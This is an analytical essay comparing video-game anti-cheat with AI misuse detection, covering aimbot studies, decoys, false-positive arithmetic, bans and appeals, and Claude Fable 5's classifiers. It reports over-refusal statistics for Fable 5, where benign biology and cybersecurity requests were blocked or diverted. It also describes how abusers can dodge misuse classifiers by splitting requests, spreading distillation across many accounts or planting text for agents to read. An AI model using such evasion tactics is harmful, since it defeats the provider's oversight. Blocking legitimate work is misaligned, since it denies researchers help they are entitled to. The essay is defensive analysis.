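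These error rates are too high for a detector that judges single shots. Kanervisto and colleagues calculated how much the detector would help if cheaters fired 1% of shots and a false accusation did as much harm as a missed cheater. At the best threshold, it reduced total harm by 60% for the strong aimbot, but by only 1–3% for the human-like one.

Averaging the scores from many shots in the same game worked much better. Fewer than ten shots were enough to recognise the ordinary aimbots easily. The error rate for the human-like one fell towards zero with more shots, but didn't reliably reach it. The researchers concluded that their aimbot remained undetectable, but this result suggests that this is true only for short samples or for cheats the company has never obtained.

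The experiment also used one old game, one type of detector and a few judges. A company could improve detection by studying more than mouse movement, and a cheat developer could make cheats harder to detect by training against a stronger detector.

### Cheats that watch the screen

Human-like movement helps a cheat avoid detection on the server. But the cheat still has to find opponents, and reading their positions from the game's memory may alert the anti-cheat on the player's computer. A visual aimbot instead uses an image-recognition model to find opponents on the screen, then moves the crosshair towards them.

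Some visual aimbots run on a second device, which receives the picture and sends mouse movements back, so the anti-cheat has no cheat program to find on the gaming computer. The movements still have to reach the game through something that looks like a mouse or controller. GamesBeat's *Call of Duty beefs up Ricochet anti-cheat to detect unapproved devices* reports that Activision has updated its system to look for such hardware. *Detecting Aimbot Cheaters in MOGs* (Shaikh, Ni and Dacier, 2026) therefore goes a little too far in calling visual aimbots "completely undetectable" by commercial kernel-level anti-cheat.

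Relying on the screen also limits a visual aimbot to what the player could see, so it can't find an opponent behind a wall, whereas hardware that reads the game's memory can. Activision is trying to prevent that too, by having Modern Warfare 4's servers withhold information that should stay hidden from a player. If this worked perfectly, cheaters could still get help with aiming at visible opponents, but not with finding hidden ones.

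Visual aimbots aren't new. DeepLearning.AI's *fake aim* describes an early product that used a second computer. Its seller withdrew it after hearing from Activision. Much less is known about how common visual aimbots are now. Shaikh and colleagues call them an emerging threat and say that aimbots that read memory are still the most common type. They also say that most visual aimbots run on the same computer as the game, but they give no figures for either claim.

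Other recent accounts are no more precise. SecureWorld's *AI Is Cheating at Video Games* (2026) says that companies now build this technology into gaming monitors and console accessories, but it gives no sales figures, and its author used AI to help explain the technical part. PlayGround.ru's *В Call of Duty предупреждают* reports that Call of Duty's developers consider AI cheats a growing threat. Activision (2026) said in February that the vast majority of matches in Black Ops 7 and Warzone had been free of cheaters, but it gave no number and did not separate AI cheats from the rest. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Internet Gaming Firms Move to Thwart AI-Distilled Cheating Ecosystems* (2026) reports that China's black market for video games exceeds 10 billion yuan, or about $1.38 billion, but that figure covers the whole market, not just AI cheats.

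Visual aimbots are evidently on sale, and at least one large publisher takes them seriously, but these sources don't show what share of cheaters use them. Ban counts wouldn't show it either, because they leave out cheaters who avoid detection.

### Decoys that only a cheat would shoot

Shaikh and colleagues propose catching visual aimbots with decoys, small coloured squares that look like arbitrary patterns to people but that the aimbot's image-recognition model detects as a player. The game displays one somewhere on the screen for a tenth of a second. Anyone might fire in that direction once by chance, but a player who keeps shooting at decoys in different places is probably using an aimbot.

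The researchers built an aimbot for a custom game and tested 100 decoys in each of five sizes. They rated each size by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100% only if both are perfect. The smallest decoys scored 57%, the next size 93%, and the three largest sizes 97–99%. Running the aimbot on a second machine made no real difference.

A company may not know which image-recognition model a cheat uses, so the researchers also tried the decoys on two newer models. The smallest decoys scored only 21% and 46%, while the largest scored 92% and 90%. They then made decoys for a publicly available Fortnite aimbot. The three smallest sizes failed, but the two largest deceived the aimbot's model in 83% and 89% of test images on average.

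These scores show how often the model mistook a decoy for a player, not how many cheaters a company would catch. The researchers didn't test how honest players react. The largest decoys are 90 pixels wide on an ordinary 1920 × 1080 screen, so some players would probably notice them, and a startled player might shoot at one.

Some aimbots only aim and leave the firing to the player. Shaikh and colleagues say that decoys would then give the server no evidence, and suggest filling the screen with them until the game becomes unplayable for the cheater. They say this wouldn't harm honest players, but it would also disrupt the game for any honest player under suspicion. Checking where the player is looking, which Counter-Strike's server already records, might be less disruptive. A crosshair that repeatedly moved to decoys would be suspicious even if the player never fired.

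Cheat developers would also respond to decoys, and could probably retrain their models to overcome them once they had collected enough examples. The researchers criticise earlier defences, which altered characters or the whole picture, because developers could overcome them in the same way.

Call of Duty players have found an accidental version of this defence. Gfinity Esports' *Call of Duty AI Cheats Are Being Countered by an Item* (2026) reports that a decorative spray sold in the game distracts some AI aimbots, though not consistently.

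### Training cheaters and detectors against each other

Coloured squares like these don't help against an ESP cheat, because a person still aims and wouldn't mistake the squares for an opponent. The cheat is also hard to detect from behaviour, since a player who guesses well looks much like one who can see through walls. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for ESP Cheater Simulation*, avoided uncertain labels by simulating both kinds of player.

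The experiments used two simple games. In one, a player collects items on an 11 × 11 board. The honest player sees only a small area ahead, while the cheater sees the whole board. In the other, blackjack, the cheater sees the dealer's hidden card and every card left in the deck.

The researchers first trained an honest player and a "pure" cheater that used the hidden information without regard to detection. They then trained a third player to mix the two styles, choosing how much to cheat at each moment. It earned points for playing well and lost points for looking suspicious to a detector. They trained the detector at the same time on the latest games, so it and the third player kept adapting to each other.

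When the penalty for looking suspicious was small, the detector outperformed one trained only against the pure cheater, probably because it saw more varied cheating. With a large penalty, the cheater took longer routes across the board and bet more cautiously at blackjack, and the detector did little better than chance. Given one game by an honest player and one by the cheater, it scored the cheater's game higher only about 60% of the time. The cheater still kept about 30–40% of the pure cheater's advantage.

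That can be a large advantage. In blackjack, the honest player lost an average of 0.03 points per hand and the pure cheater won 0.70. A cheater who kept 30–40% of that difference would win about 0.19 to 0.26 points per hand.

The detector had to keep learning, because when the researchers stopped updating it, the cheater could win more without looking any more suspicious. They also compared a detector that examined every move with two that used only the length of the game or the player's score. The first was clearly better when all three kept training, but there was little difference when they didn't. A company that tests its detectors only on old cheats could therefore fail to see which detector would work best against new cheats.

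The simulation gives the cheater an unrealistic advantage by revealing exactly how suspicious each game looked. A real cheater usually learns only whether a ban follows. The detector also has an unrealistic advantage, because all the honest games come from one well-trained player, while real people vary widely in how they play.

Park and colleagues suggest looking at several games together, and a rough calculation supports this. If the games were independent and the detector's scores followed a bell curve, averaging the scores from 100 games would catch about 90% of these cheaters at a false-positive rate of 1%. A cheater who expected this could cheat even less, but would give up more of the advantage.

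### Does looking human limit the advantage?

The GAN-Aimbots results give some support to the idea that a cheat can't do much harm if it has to look human. The human-like aimbot reacted to opponents in the same area as the strong one, but it improved accuracy only 46% as much and added only 34% as many kills.

But the argument is about how well the cheater plays, and a cheat can help a weak player a lot without making them unusually good. Suppose a game investigates anyone who hits with more than 50% of shots, because almost no honest player does. An unrestricted aimbot could hit with 90%, so the limit prevents the worst cheating. An expert who hits with 48% can gain only two percentage points without being investigated, but a beginner who hits with 15% can gain 35, more than tripling their hits.

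The beginner's opponents suffer too, because they expected to face another beginner and lose to someone who aims like an expert. Most competitive games match players by skill, so after enough wins the cheater will face real experts and stop winning so easily. By then the cheater has spoiled many matches and reached an undeserved rank.

A company could look for sudden improvement, as Kanervisto and colleagues suggest, but a new account has no history to compare with. The researchers also found almost no correlation between players' skill without cheats and how suspicious those players looked when using the human-like aimbot, so weak players were no easier to catch. They call this result preliminary.

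Hidden information causes a different problem. Suppose a player has to choose between two doors 20 times in a match, and an opponent is waiting behind one of them each time. An honest player with no clues will choose correctly about ten times. A player who uses an ESP cheat every time will choose correctly all 20 times, which would happen by luck in only about one in a million matches.

Now suppose the cheater uses the cheat for only the four most important choices and guesses the other 16. The cheater will get 12 right on average, and an honest player will do at least that well in about a quarter of matches. If those four choices decide the match, the cheater keeps most of the benefit and looks only slightly lucky. Either door is a normal choice, so the cheater doesn't have to play any worse to look human.

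The simulated cheaters lost more than this, giving up 60–70% of their advantage. How much a real cheater would lose probably depends on the game. When every moment matters about equally, using the cheat less means winning less, but when a few moments decide the game, a cheater can save it for those.

### Misuse that looks like ordinary work

None of these experiments tested AI misuse, so applying their results to it is an inference. Having to imitate ordinary customers should hinder an abuser who needs to do something they don't, but not much if the abuser wants the same answer as an honest customer.

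An abuser who imitates a person may have to give up speed. If the criminals who broke into a software supplier in about 34 hours had worked at one person's pace, they would have looked less suspicious, but the victims would have had more time to notice and cancel the stolen login tokens. An influence campaign that posted no more than a normal person would also lose much of its reach.

A fraudster who wants a convincing email loses much less by posing as an honest user. A message asking staff to confirm their passwords may read the same whether a thief or the company's own security team requested it. A false explanation changes how the request looks to the provider but doesn't make the email less useful to the thief. As with the choice between two doors, the abuser gets the full benefit from something that honest people also do.

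Distillation combines both cases. Its individual questions are often ordinary already and need no disguise, but their number is suspicious. Suppose a company wants a million answers and an account can send 200 requests a day without standing out. One account would need almost 14 years, and 500 accounts would need ten days. Splitting the requests doesn't make the answers worse, so the cost of hiding the volume depends mostly on the price of accounts.

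Splitting a harmful project into harmless-looking requests has another drawback for the abuser, who has to know what to ask for and how to combine the answers. An unskilled criminal may lack that knowledge. In games, a human-like aimbot helps beginners most, whereas splitting requests probably works best for people who already have some expertise. Having to split requests may therefore stop many amateurs while still letting a state espionage unit get most of what it wanted.

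Providers can respond by judging a longer record of requests, just as averaging many shots exposed the human-like aimbot. But they have to recognise which requests belong together, and honest security staff may ask the same series of questions as an attacker.

Decoys might help detect some intrusions. A company could leave false login details on its own network, where employees have no reason to use them but an intruding AI agent might. Any attempt to use them would alert the company, which could then tell the AI provider. Decoys wouldn't help detect fraudulent emails or distillation, because neither requires the abuser to touch anything an honest user would leave alone.

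Training abusers and detectors against each other could be useful for a wider range of misuse. A provider could train a simulated abuser against its misuse classifiers, and would know which conversations were harmful because it had created them. This would show how well a detector works against an abuser who adapts, which a fixed set of examples, such as the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, can't do. Scoring the abuser is hard, though. A simulated blackjack player wins or loses points, but there is no equally simple measure of how much a collection of innocent-looking answers would help a criminal. With a poor measure, the simulated abuser might learn to avoid detection by no longer asking for anything harmful.

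## What do false accusations cost?

A company can always catch more abusers by acting on weaker evidence, but it will also accuse more innocent people. When cheating or misuse is rare, a detector can easily flag more innocent people than guilty ones. Game companies have sometimes banned thousands of honest players at once, though they reversed most of the large mistakes after finding the cause. AI companies have milder options than a ban, such as passing a suspicious request to a weaker model. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in 2026, and it frustrated users including scientists and security researchers doing legitimate work.

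### Why a 1% error rate can be too high

Suppose 2% of a game's million players cheat, and its detector has a recall of 78% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the figures for Anthropic's self-assessment method on Fable 5. The detector would flag 15,600 of the 20,000 cheaters and 9,800 of the 980,000 honest players. Its precision would be 61%, so nearly two in five of the accused would be innocent.

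Now suppose the detector checks a million conversations with an AI model, and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. It flags 78 of the 100 harmful conversations and 9,999 of the harmless ones, or about 128 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The detector hasn't changed, but its precision is now below 1%.

| | False-positive rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
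| Players, 2% cheating | 1% | 15,600 | 9,800 | 61% |
| Players, 2% cheating | 0.01% | 15,600 | 98 | 99.4% |
| Conversations, 1 in 10,000 harmful | 1% | 78 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Conversations, 1 in 10,000 harmful | 0.01% | 78 | 100 | 44% |

Both base rates are illustrative. The rows with a 0.01% false-positive rate are optimistic, because a threshold strict enough to achieve that rate would normally reduce recall below 78%.

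The general formula is:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

For 99% of flagged conversations to be harmful in this example, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 1.3 million harmless conversations. That would be hard to verify, because to be 95% confident, a company would need to run the detector on nearly four million conversations it knew were harmless and get no false alarms.

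The false-positive rate per conversation also understates the risk to a regular customer. If the detector's mistakes are independent, a 1% rate gives someone who has 20 harmless conversations a month, or 240 a year, a 91% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. At 0.01%, the chance is about 2.4%. At the 1% rate, a provider that banned people after one flag would ban most of its regular customers within a year, so one flag can justify only a closer look.

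### Bans that hit thousands of players at once

In July 2010, Valve wrongly banned about 12,000 people from Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 over two weeks. Valve's anti-cheat software compared a game file on the player's disk with the copy in memory. The two could differ if Steam, Valve's game store, was updating the file at the time. Gabe Newell, who runs Valve, apologised to the players by email. Valve lifted the bans and gave the players copies of Left 4 Dead 2, another of its games.

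Another company's software caused a similar problem in October 2023, when the chip maker AMD released a graphics driver with a feature called Anti-Lag+. The feature made Counter-Strike 2 respond faster by redirecting some of the game's functions. Cheats alter games in the same way, so VAC banned players who had turned the feature on. Valve told AMD's customers to leave it off and said it could find and reverse the bans once AMD had fixed the driver. The number of players affected is unknown. VAC correctly detected that the game was being altered, but the players had only turned on a feature of their graphics driver.

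In November 2026, an Apex Legends update wrongly banned about 1,000 players. Respawn turned off the faulty detection and announced the next day that it had reversed all the bans (Kicevski, 2026, *Apex Legends Reverses About 1,000 Incorrect Bans After Anti-Cheat Error*).

These errors affected many people but were fairly easy to correct. The victims shared the same file conflict, driver or update, so once the company found the cause, it could identify them and unban them together. When thousands of players complain at once, it is also hard for a company to assume that they are all lying. A player whom a behavioural detector flags for being unusually good has no such group to cite as evidence.

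Sometimes nobody outside the company can tell whether a ban was a mistake. After a newer game also called Modern Warfare 2 came out in 2022, players complained of permanent bans they couldn't explain. PC Gamer's *It looks like Call of Duty's anti-cheat is permabanning innocent players* describes two players' theory that Ricochet had flagged ordinary graphics card and mouse utilities as cheats. That would resemble the AMD case, but the players had no way to prove it.

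### Getting somebody else banned

Cheaters can also cause false positives on purpose. Insider Gaming's *Exploit Reveals RICOCHET Anti-Cheat has Falsely Banned Thousands of Players* reports that in October 2024, a user on X described a way to get honest Call of Duty players permanently banned by sending them a message or friend request containing the name of a type of cheat. Apparently, Ricochet treated the phrase as evidence of a cheat even when somebody else had sent it.

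Activision said it had fixed the flaw and restored a "small number of legitimate player accounts". Zebleer, the user on X, estimated that there had been thousands. Both had an interest in their own version, and neither published evidence that would settle the number.

Attackers could exploit the flaw because Ricochet apparently counted something as evidence without checking who had put it there. More recent accounts describe Counter-Strike 2 cheaters exploiting the same weakness in a behavioural detector by luring opponents into kills that look suspicious. In both cases, an attacker who knows what a company looks for can make an honest player produce it.

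A cheater who steals somebody's account can also get its owner banned, and a ban on the owner's hardware may remain after the owner recovers the account. Kicevski reports that Respawn had trouble removing such bans because its system had also wrongly flagged certain devices.

AI providers already face account theft, as the case of the stolen access key showed. Banning the company that owned the key would have punished the victim, whereas cancelling the key stops the thief and lets the company continue with a new one.

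The 2024 flaw suggests that outsiders could also get innocent AI customers accused of misuse, though this is an inference from games. AI agents read emails, websites and documents written by strangers. Somebody could plant alarming text in one of these, and a poorly designed detector might flag the customer whose agent read it. An AI provider can usually distinguish the customer's instructions from material the agent retrieved, because the two enter the conversation in different ways, so it should require evidence from those instructions or the agent's later actions before it punishes anyone.

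### When two detectors make the same mistake

A game company can reduce wrongful bans by acting only when several signals agree. Suppose it bans a player only if two detectors flag them, and each detector has a recall of 78% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If their results are independent, the number of wrongly accused players in the million-player game falls from 9,800 to 98. Recall also falls, to about 61%, because both detectors have to flag the cheater.

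Detectors that examine similar evidence aren't independent, though. An exceptional player may have both unusually accurate aim and an unusually high win rate. If the second detector also flags half the honest players the first flagged, 4,900 are still accused.

Something like this may have happened during the beta test of Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 4 in September 2026, when Activision banned FormaL, a professional player for the team OpTic, and quickly reversed the ban. *Call of Duty RICOCHET Team Just Admitted They Placed An Erroneous Player Ban* (Parreno, 2026) reports that Activision blamed "a unique overlap between separate detections". Activision didn't say which detections overlapped, so the mistake may have had nothing to do with FormaL's skill. Parreno also repeats a claim that the company had never before admitted to a false ban, which overlooks the accounts it restored in 2024.

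Reports from other players may add less evidence than they seem to. Activision said in 2025 that many reports were inaccurate because the reported player had used a legitimate ability that reveals where opponents are. A behavioural detector that ignored these abilities could make the same mistake about the same kill. In that case, the player's report would not independently confirm the detector's flag.

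Signals are more useful when they come from different kinds of evidence, such as a known cheat program on the computer and strange behaviour in the match. AI companies don't scan users' computers, but they can combine a conversation with payment details, links to banned accounts or a report from a victim. Two classifiers that read the same conversation might both mistake a novelist's poisoning scene for a real plan. Payment details wouldn't usually mislead in the same way, although an honest customer may share a card or an internet connection with a banned user.

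### What human reviewers add

A human reviewer can recognise an innocent explanation that the detector wasn't designed to account for, but checking every flag takes a lot of time. In the example with a million conversations, the detector flagged 10,077. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 840 hours and find 78 harmful conversations. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the detector would flag only 178, and reading them would take about 15 hours.

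Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they confirm 95% of the harmful conversations they see and clear 99% of the harmless ones. They would still accuse about 100 innocent people and 74 guilty ones from the first batch, assuming each conversation came from a different person. Like any other detector, even very good human review may be too inaccurate if nearly everyone reviewed is innocent.

The shooter Wardogs had an especially public false ban in September 2026. A cheater kept killing the streamer Summit1g through the walls of a building. Summit1g reported the cheater and was then permanently banned. yasimas (2026), in *新作FPSの「AIアンチチート」で有名配信者が誤BAN、CEOが謝罪*, explains that Wardogs combines AI detection with human review, and that the moderator, not the AI, had confused the two players.

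Bulkhead, the game's developer, soon lifted the ban. *Замість читера забанили відомого стримера* (Задворський, 2026) reports that Bulkhead's chief executive, Joe Brammer, posted a video joking about players who had wanted a human involved in anti-cheat decisions, then pointed out the employee who had made the mistake. We can't tell from one mix-up whether AI detection is safer than human review, but a simple check that the banned account was the one in the evidence would probably have prevented this mistake.

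Activision described a different arrangement that same month. GamerHeadlines' *Call Of Duty Anti-Cheat Boss Explains Ban Reviews* (2026) summarises an interview with David Andrews, who leads Call of Duty's security team. He said that automated systems issue the vast majority of bans and that these systems have been reviewed. This seems to mean that staff approve a detection method, which then bans players without anyone deciding each case.

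Staff can still examine individual players. Andrews said they have data on the player's inputs during a match, records that show sudden changes in performance, and a tool that reconstructs the whole match. In late 2024, Activision enlarged the team that reviews clips, prioritising players its detectors had flagged. In 2025, it said people validated enforcement based on machine-learning analysis of replays. Activision therefore appears to rely more on people when the evidence is a player's behaviour than when it is a known cheat program, which makes sense because good aim is much more ambiguous evidence.

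Approving a method once takes far less work than reviewing every player, but a mistake in the method can ban everyone with the same unusual software, whereas a careless moderator might ban one wrong person. A company could reduce that risk by trying a new detection on a small number of players first, or by stopping automatically if the number of bans suddenly jumps.

AI companies can also replace some human review with a second, more accurate classifier. Anthropic has described a system where a classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and sends anything suspicious to one that uses more. The first classifier can wrongly flag many exchanges because the user gets a refusal only if the second one flags them too. Claude Opus 5 uses a similar two-step check for cybersecurity requests and diverts them less often than Fable 5 does, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another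 Opus*. Adding a second check is easier for an AI provider than for a game company that relies on people to watch replays, though the second classifier still has to detect something the first one missed.

### Appeals and compensation

An appeal gives a company a chance to correct a mistaken ban, but an innocent player and a cheater will often say the same thing. After Activision banned the streamer BobbyPoff on 3 October 2024, he insisted he had never cheated, but he couldn't get the decision overturned. Dexerto's *CoD developers admit RICOCHET Anti-Cheat incorrectly banned accounts* reports that Zebleer later said BobbyPoff was a victim of the message flaw. If that is correct, BobbyPoff could hardly have explained the ban, because he didn't know about the flaw.

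Companies often withhold the evidence because cheat developers could use it to improve their cheats. Players then have to try to disprove an accusation without knowing what it is. The law firm Fenwick's *AI Moderation and Anti-Cheat Systems Could Become the Next Wave* (2026) predicts that more of these disputes will reach court as game accounts become tied to real money.

Reviewers could sometimes check an appeal without revealing the evidence. Someone who hadn't made the first decision could look at the case again, and they could search for other banned players with the same software or hardware. A cluster of similar appeals might be the first sign of a faulty update. Parreno also asks whether an ordinary player would have got a ban reversed as quickly as FormaL did. A company could answer that by publishing how long appeals take and how many succeed.

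Anthropic publishes some of these figures. The table gives three half-years, with the number of bans for late 2025 as quoted by No AI Lockout, a campaign for better appeals:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
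| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, the number of bans rose about eightfold and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. This could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes per ban, that its reviewers became better at finding them, or that it banned more people for reasons that were easy to disprove. Anthropic doesn't give separate appeal success rates for different kinds of ban, so it isn't possible to tell from its figures which explanation is right.

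The figures can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate either. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned 0.37% of its bans, but most banned users never appealed. If those users were innocent as often as the people who did appeal, around 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. That is probably far too high, because someone running hundreds of fake accounts has less reason to appeal than an honest customer who needs one account back. The true number could still be well above the 42,000 bans that were overturned, since some innocent people give up and reviewers may reject some valid appeals.

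A company could get a better estimate by reviewing a random sample of bans, whether or not the users had appealed. It would then know how often its reviewers disagreed with the original decision and could identify which detections produced the most mistakes. AI providers would also need to keep enough of each conversation to judge it fairly. Anthropic gives this as one reason for keeping Fable 5 conversations for 30 days. Customers lose some privacy, but the stored conversations may help clear them of a false accusation.

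Providers can also compensate people they wrongly ban. Valve's free copies of Left 4 Dead 2 were a reasonable apology to players who had lost access to an online game for at most two weeks. An AI provider could refund a subscription, but if the ban had stopped a company's product from working, the refund might cover only a small part of the damage. For business customers, a warning before the ban and a fast appeal would probably help more than compensation afterwards. An immediate ban still makes sense when an attack is under way.

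### Claude Fable 5's harmless requests

Companies can also match the penalty to the strength of the evidence. Call of Duty moves PCs that fail a security check into a separate pool, and Techopedia points out that this avoids treating every failed check as malicious. Anthropic did something similar with Fable 5. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was told about the switch.

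Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and estimated that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Complaints started almost immediately. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes users whose harmless prompts triggered the safeguards on the first message. The headline is misleading because the 5% refers to all sessions, not to greetings. Anthropic also apologised for a separate safeguard on AI development that it had hidden from users. In its statement to Fortune (2026), the company warned that people might see more false positives as it adjusted the classifiers to new threats.

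Outside testers ran into the safeguards more often than the average customer did. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects several of their results. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, recorded a switch on about 8% of its tasks. *Agents' Last Exam*, a test of long tasks, reported a rate of about 35%. Vals AI, another testing company, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions.

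These results are consistent with Anthropic's estimate, because the tests contained far more science than most people's conversations do. They also show how uneven the burden was, since a biologist could have encountered the safeguards repeatedly while a novelist might never have seen them.

The 5% includes requests that really were harmful, so it isn't a false-positive rate either. But those requests were probably a tiny minority. If one session in 10,000 were harmful and the safeguards triggered in 5% of sessions, at most one in 500 of the affected sessions would be harmful.

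#### Why Anthropic chose to flag too much

Much of this over-flagging was deliberate. A product manager at Anthropic told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic could not yet reliably separate dangerous biology requests from the rest, so it diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. It argued that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

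For cybersecurity, Anthropic used what it calls a safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request has to look very different from its true purpose to get through. The margin also gives some protection when people find a way past the classifiers, because those who get only slightly past the boundary reach material that Anthropic blocked out of caution, not the most dangerous capabilities.

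In a later post, Anthropic divided cybersecurity work into four groups:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- **High-risk dual uses**, such as testing a company's defences by breaking in. Security professionals do this every day, but Anthropic blocks it until it has better ways to identify them.
- **Low-risk dual uses**, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic allows many of these requests but still blocks a large share as part of the safety margin.
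- **Benign uses**, such as debugging, installing security updates and analysing malware. The classifiers should allow these, so a block is usually a mistake.

Under this division, blocking a routine debugging request is a false positive, but blocking an authorised break-in test is what Anthropic intends, even if the person asking is honest. With better classifiers, the provider can wrongly block fewer debugging requests, but it needs to know who is asking before it can allow the break-in test.

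A serious objection to the whole approach is that it also inconveniences people who protect others from attack. Anthropic itself argues that finding and reporting software flaws generally helps defenders more than attackers. If Fable 5 refuses to help a hospital's security team find a flaw, a criminal may find it first. Switching to Opus 4.8 reduces this risk when the older model can do the work, but it helps least with difficult flaws, where the team would most want Fable 5.

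#### How the safeguards changed

One of the changes increased false positives. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a suspension, it had a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic accepted the extra mistakes to close a gap in the safeguards.

The biology safeguards became less restrictive in August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules behind the classifier, consulted experts and retrained it on more detailed examples of harmless use. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related switches to another model fell by about 85%. People could get more help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, and health professionals with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable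 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

An 85% reduction is a large improvement for users. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but doesn't give the share of harmful requests that each version missed. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the reduction came from more accurate classification and how much from accepting more risk.

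Anthropic has started to verify professional researchers as well as check their requests. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to models with less restrictive biology safeguards. But a student or independent researcher without the right credentials may keep getting the weaker model.

### A wrong ban, a wrong refusal and a wrong switch

A wrong ban mostly harms the person banned. A player may lose access to a game they paid for and a rank that took years to earn, and Steam displays VAC bans on players' public profiles. Someone banned from Claude loses its help with everything, including work unrelated to the accusation. Anthropic lets banned individual users export their data, which helps them move to another provider, but a business that built its product on Claude may have to rebuild part of it.

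A user who is wrongly refused usually loses one answer and can rephrase the question or try another model, but an AI agent that is refused halfway through a long task may fail the whole task. If the question is wrongly switched to another model instead, the user still gets an answer, often a good one. Vals AI's results give a rough idea of how much difference switching makes. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.6% when the refusals counted as wrong answers.

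The weaker model won't always be good enough. On Agents' Last Exam, Opus 4.8 completed 15.8% of the tasks, while Fable 5 completed 22.8% of those it attempted without a switch. The two figures don't cover exactly the same tasks, but they suggest that after a switch, a user could complete nearly a third fewer difficult tasks.

A switch to another model can also mislead people who don't notice it. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, so testers who looked only at the answers could attribute Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5. Most testers used the programming interface, where they had to turn on switching themselves. The default there was a refusal, which is more annoying than a switch but harder to overlook.

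How much evidence a company needs should depend on which of these mistakes it risks. In the example with 128 harmless conversations for each harmful one, if a wrong switch wastes five minutes, honest people lose about 11 hours in total for each harmful conversation stopped. That loss is small if it prevents a serious cyberattack. If each mistake instead led to a ban and a week of lost work, the total would be about two and a half years. A provider might still accept that to prevent a biological attack, but it would be far too much to stop one person from writing spam.

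This calculation assumes that the switch prevents the harm. It probably does if the abuser needs something only the strongest model can provide, such as a difficult software exploit. It does little against a fraudster who wants a convincing email, because Opus 4.8 can write one too. For fraud, the provider needs to refuse the request or gather enough evidence to close the account.

A few people also lose much more than the average. Five minutes is a fair guess for someone who is unnecessarily switched to a weaker model once a month. A toxicologist whose questions all go to the weaker model has effectively lost access to Fable 5 for work, even though Anthropic has never accused them of anything. They have no ban to appeal, so they need a way to prove who they are before they ask their questions.

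## Do bans work when accounts can be replaced?

A ban can hurt an honest user more than a cheater, because the honest user usually has one account and can lose years of progress or the use of a product built on it, while the cheater may have another account ready. A ban therefore deters abuse only if the expense, effort and risk of replacing the account outweigh what the abuser gains before the next ban. Game companies have made replacing accounts harder or riskier with phone checks, hardware bans and lawsuits, but many cheaters still return. Anthropic reported the same problem in February 2026, when it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Finding the accounts that share an operator and removing them together is the game defence that carries over best to AI models.

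### What a banned cheater has to replace

The most obvious cost of a ban is the price of the game. In 2018, TechSpot noted that getting around a VAC ban usually meant opening a new Steam account with a different phone number and buying the games again. The old account also loses much of its value. PCGamesN's *Valve VAC bans a million CS2 accounts in one day* explains that a banned player can't send items to other accounts or play other multiplayer games that VAC protects.

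Cheaters can prepare for bans by using a second account. Valve banned an unusually large number of accounts just after a Steam sale in July 2017, and Digital Trends suggested that players had bought discounted games on second accounts for cheating. A ban would then cost them only the discounted game and would not affect their main account.

A hardware ban applies to the computer instead of the account. Under Activision's *Call of Duty Security and Enforcement Policy*, a banned device can't play online, whoever logs in, and the ban can extend to past and future Call of Duty games. To play online again, a cheater has to replace parts or buy a "spoofer", a program that disguises the computer's hardware. The ban can also block a sibling who shares the computer or a stranger who buys it second-hand.

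When a game is free, a banned player can return without buying another copy. Activision acknowledged in 2025 that banned players of games such as Warzone make new accounts. In April 2026, it began to require a text-message code for new PC accounts that play for free. Players who own a Call of Duty game from the last two years are exempt, presumably because a ban would already take away a game they paid for.

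Cheaters can buy an account instead of starting from nothing. *Call of Duty's RICOCHET Team Details Its Fight* (Kicevski, 2026) describes a market in stolen accounts, old accounts that look trustworthy, and accounts that have already qualified for ranked play. Sellers also stock up in advance. Ranked play in Valve's game Deadlock restarted on 5 November 2026, and within three days a player-run account on X was warning that bot farms were building game accounts for it, according to *Deadlock Bot Farms Are Building Accounts for Ranked Play* (Kicevski, 2026).

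Stolen accounts are especially bad because the ban falls on the victim. One way to steal a Call of Duty account was to link a new PC profile to somebody else's Activision login. In 2025, Activision started making players prove they controlled the account before linking it, and it said this had blocked more than 10,000 suspicious links within a few weeks.

### How often a ban has to come

The clearest example of replaceable accounts comes from bots that don't try to win. Counter-Strike 2 occasionally gives players a case, a virtual box they can sell. Farming bots sit in matches to collect these cases. HotHardware's *Valve Bans Nearly 1 Million Steam Accounts In Massive Farmer Bot Purge* explains that each one earns only a few cents, so an operator needs many accounts.

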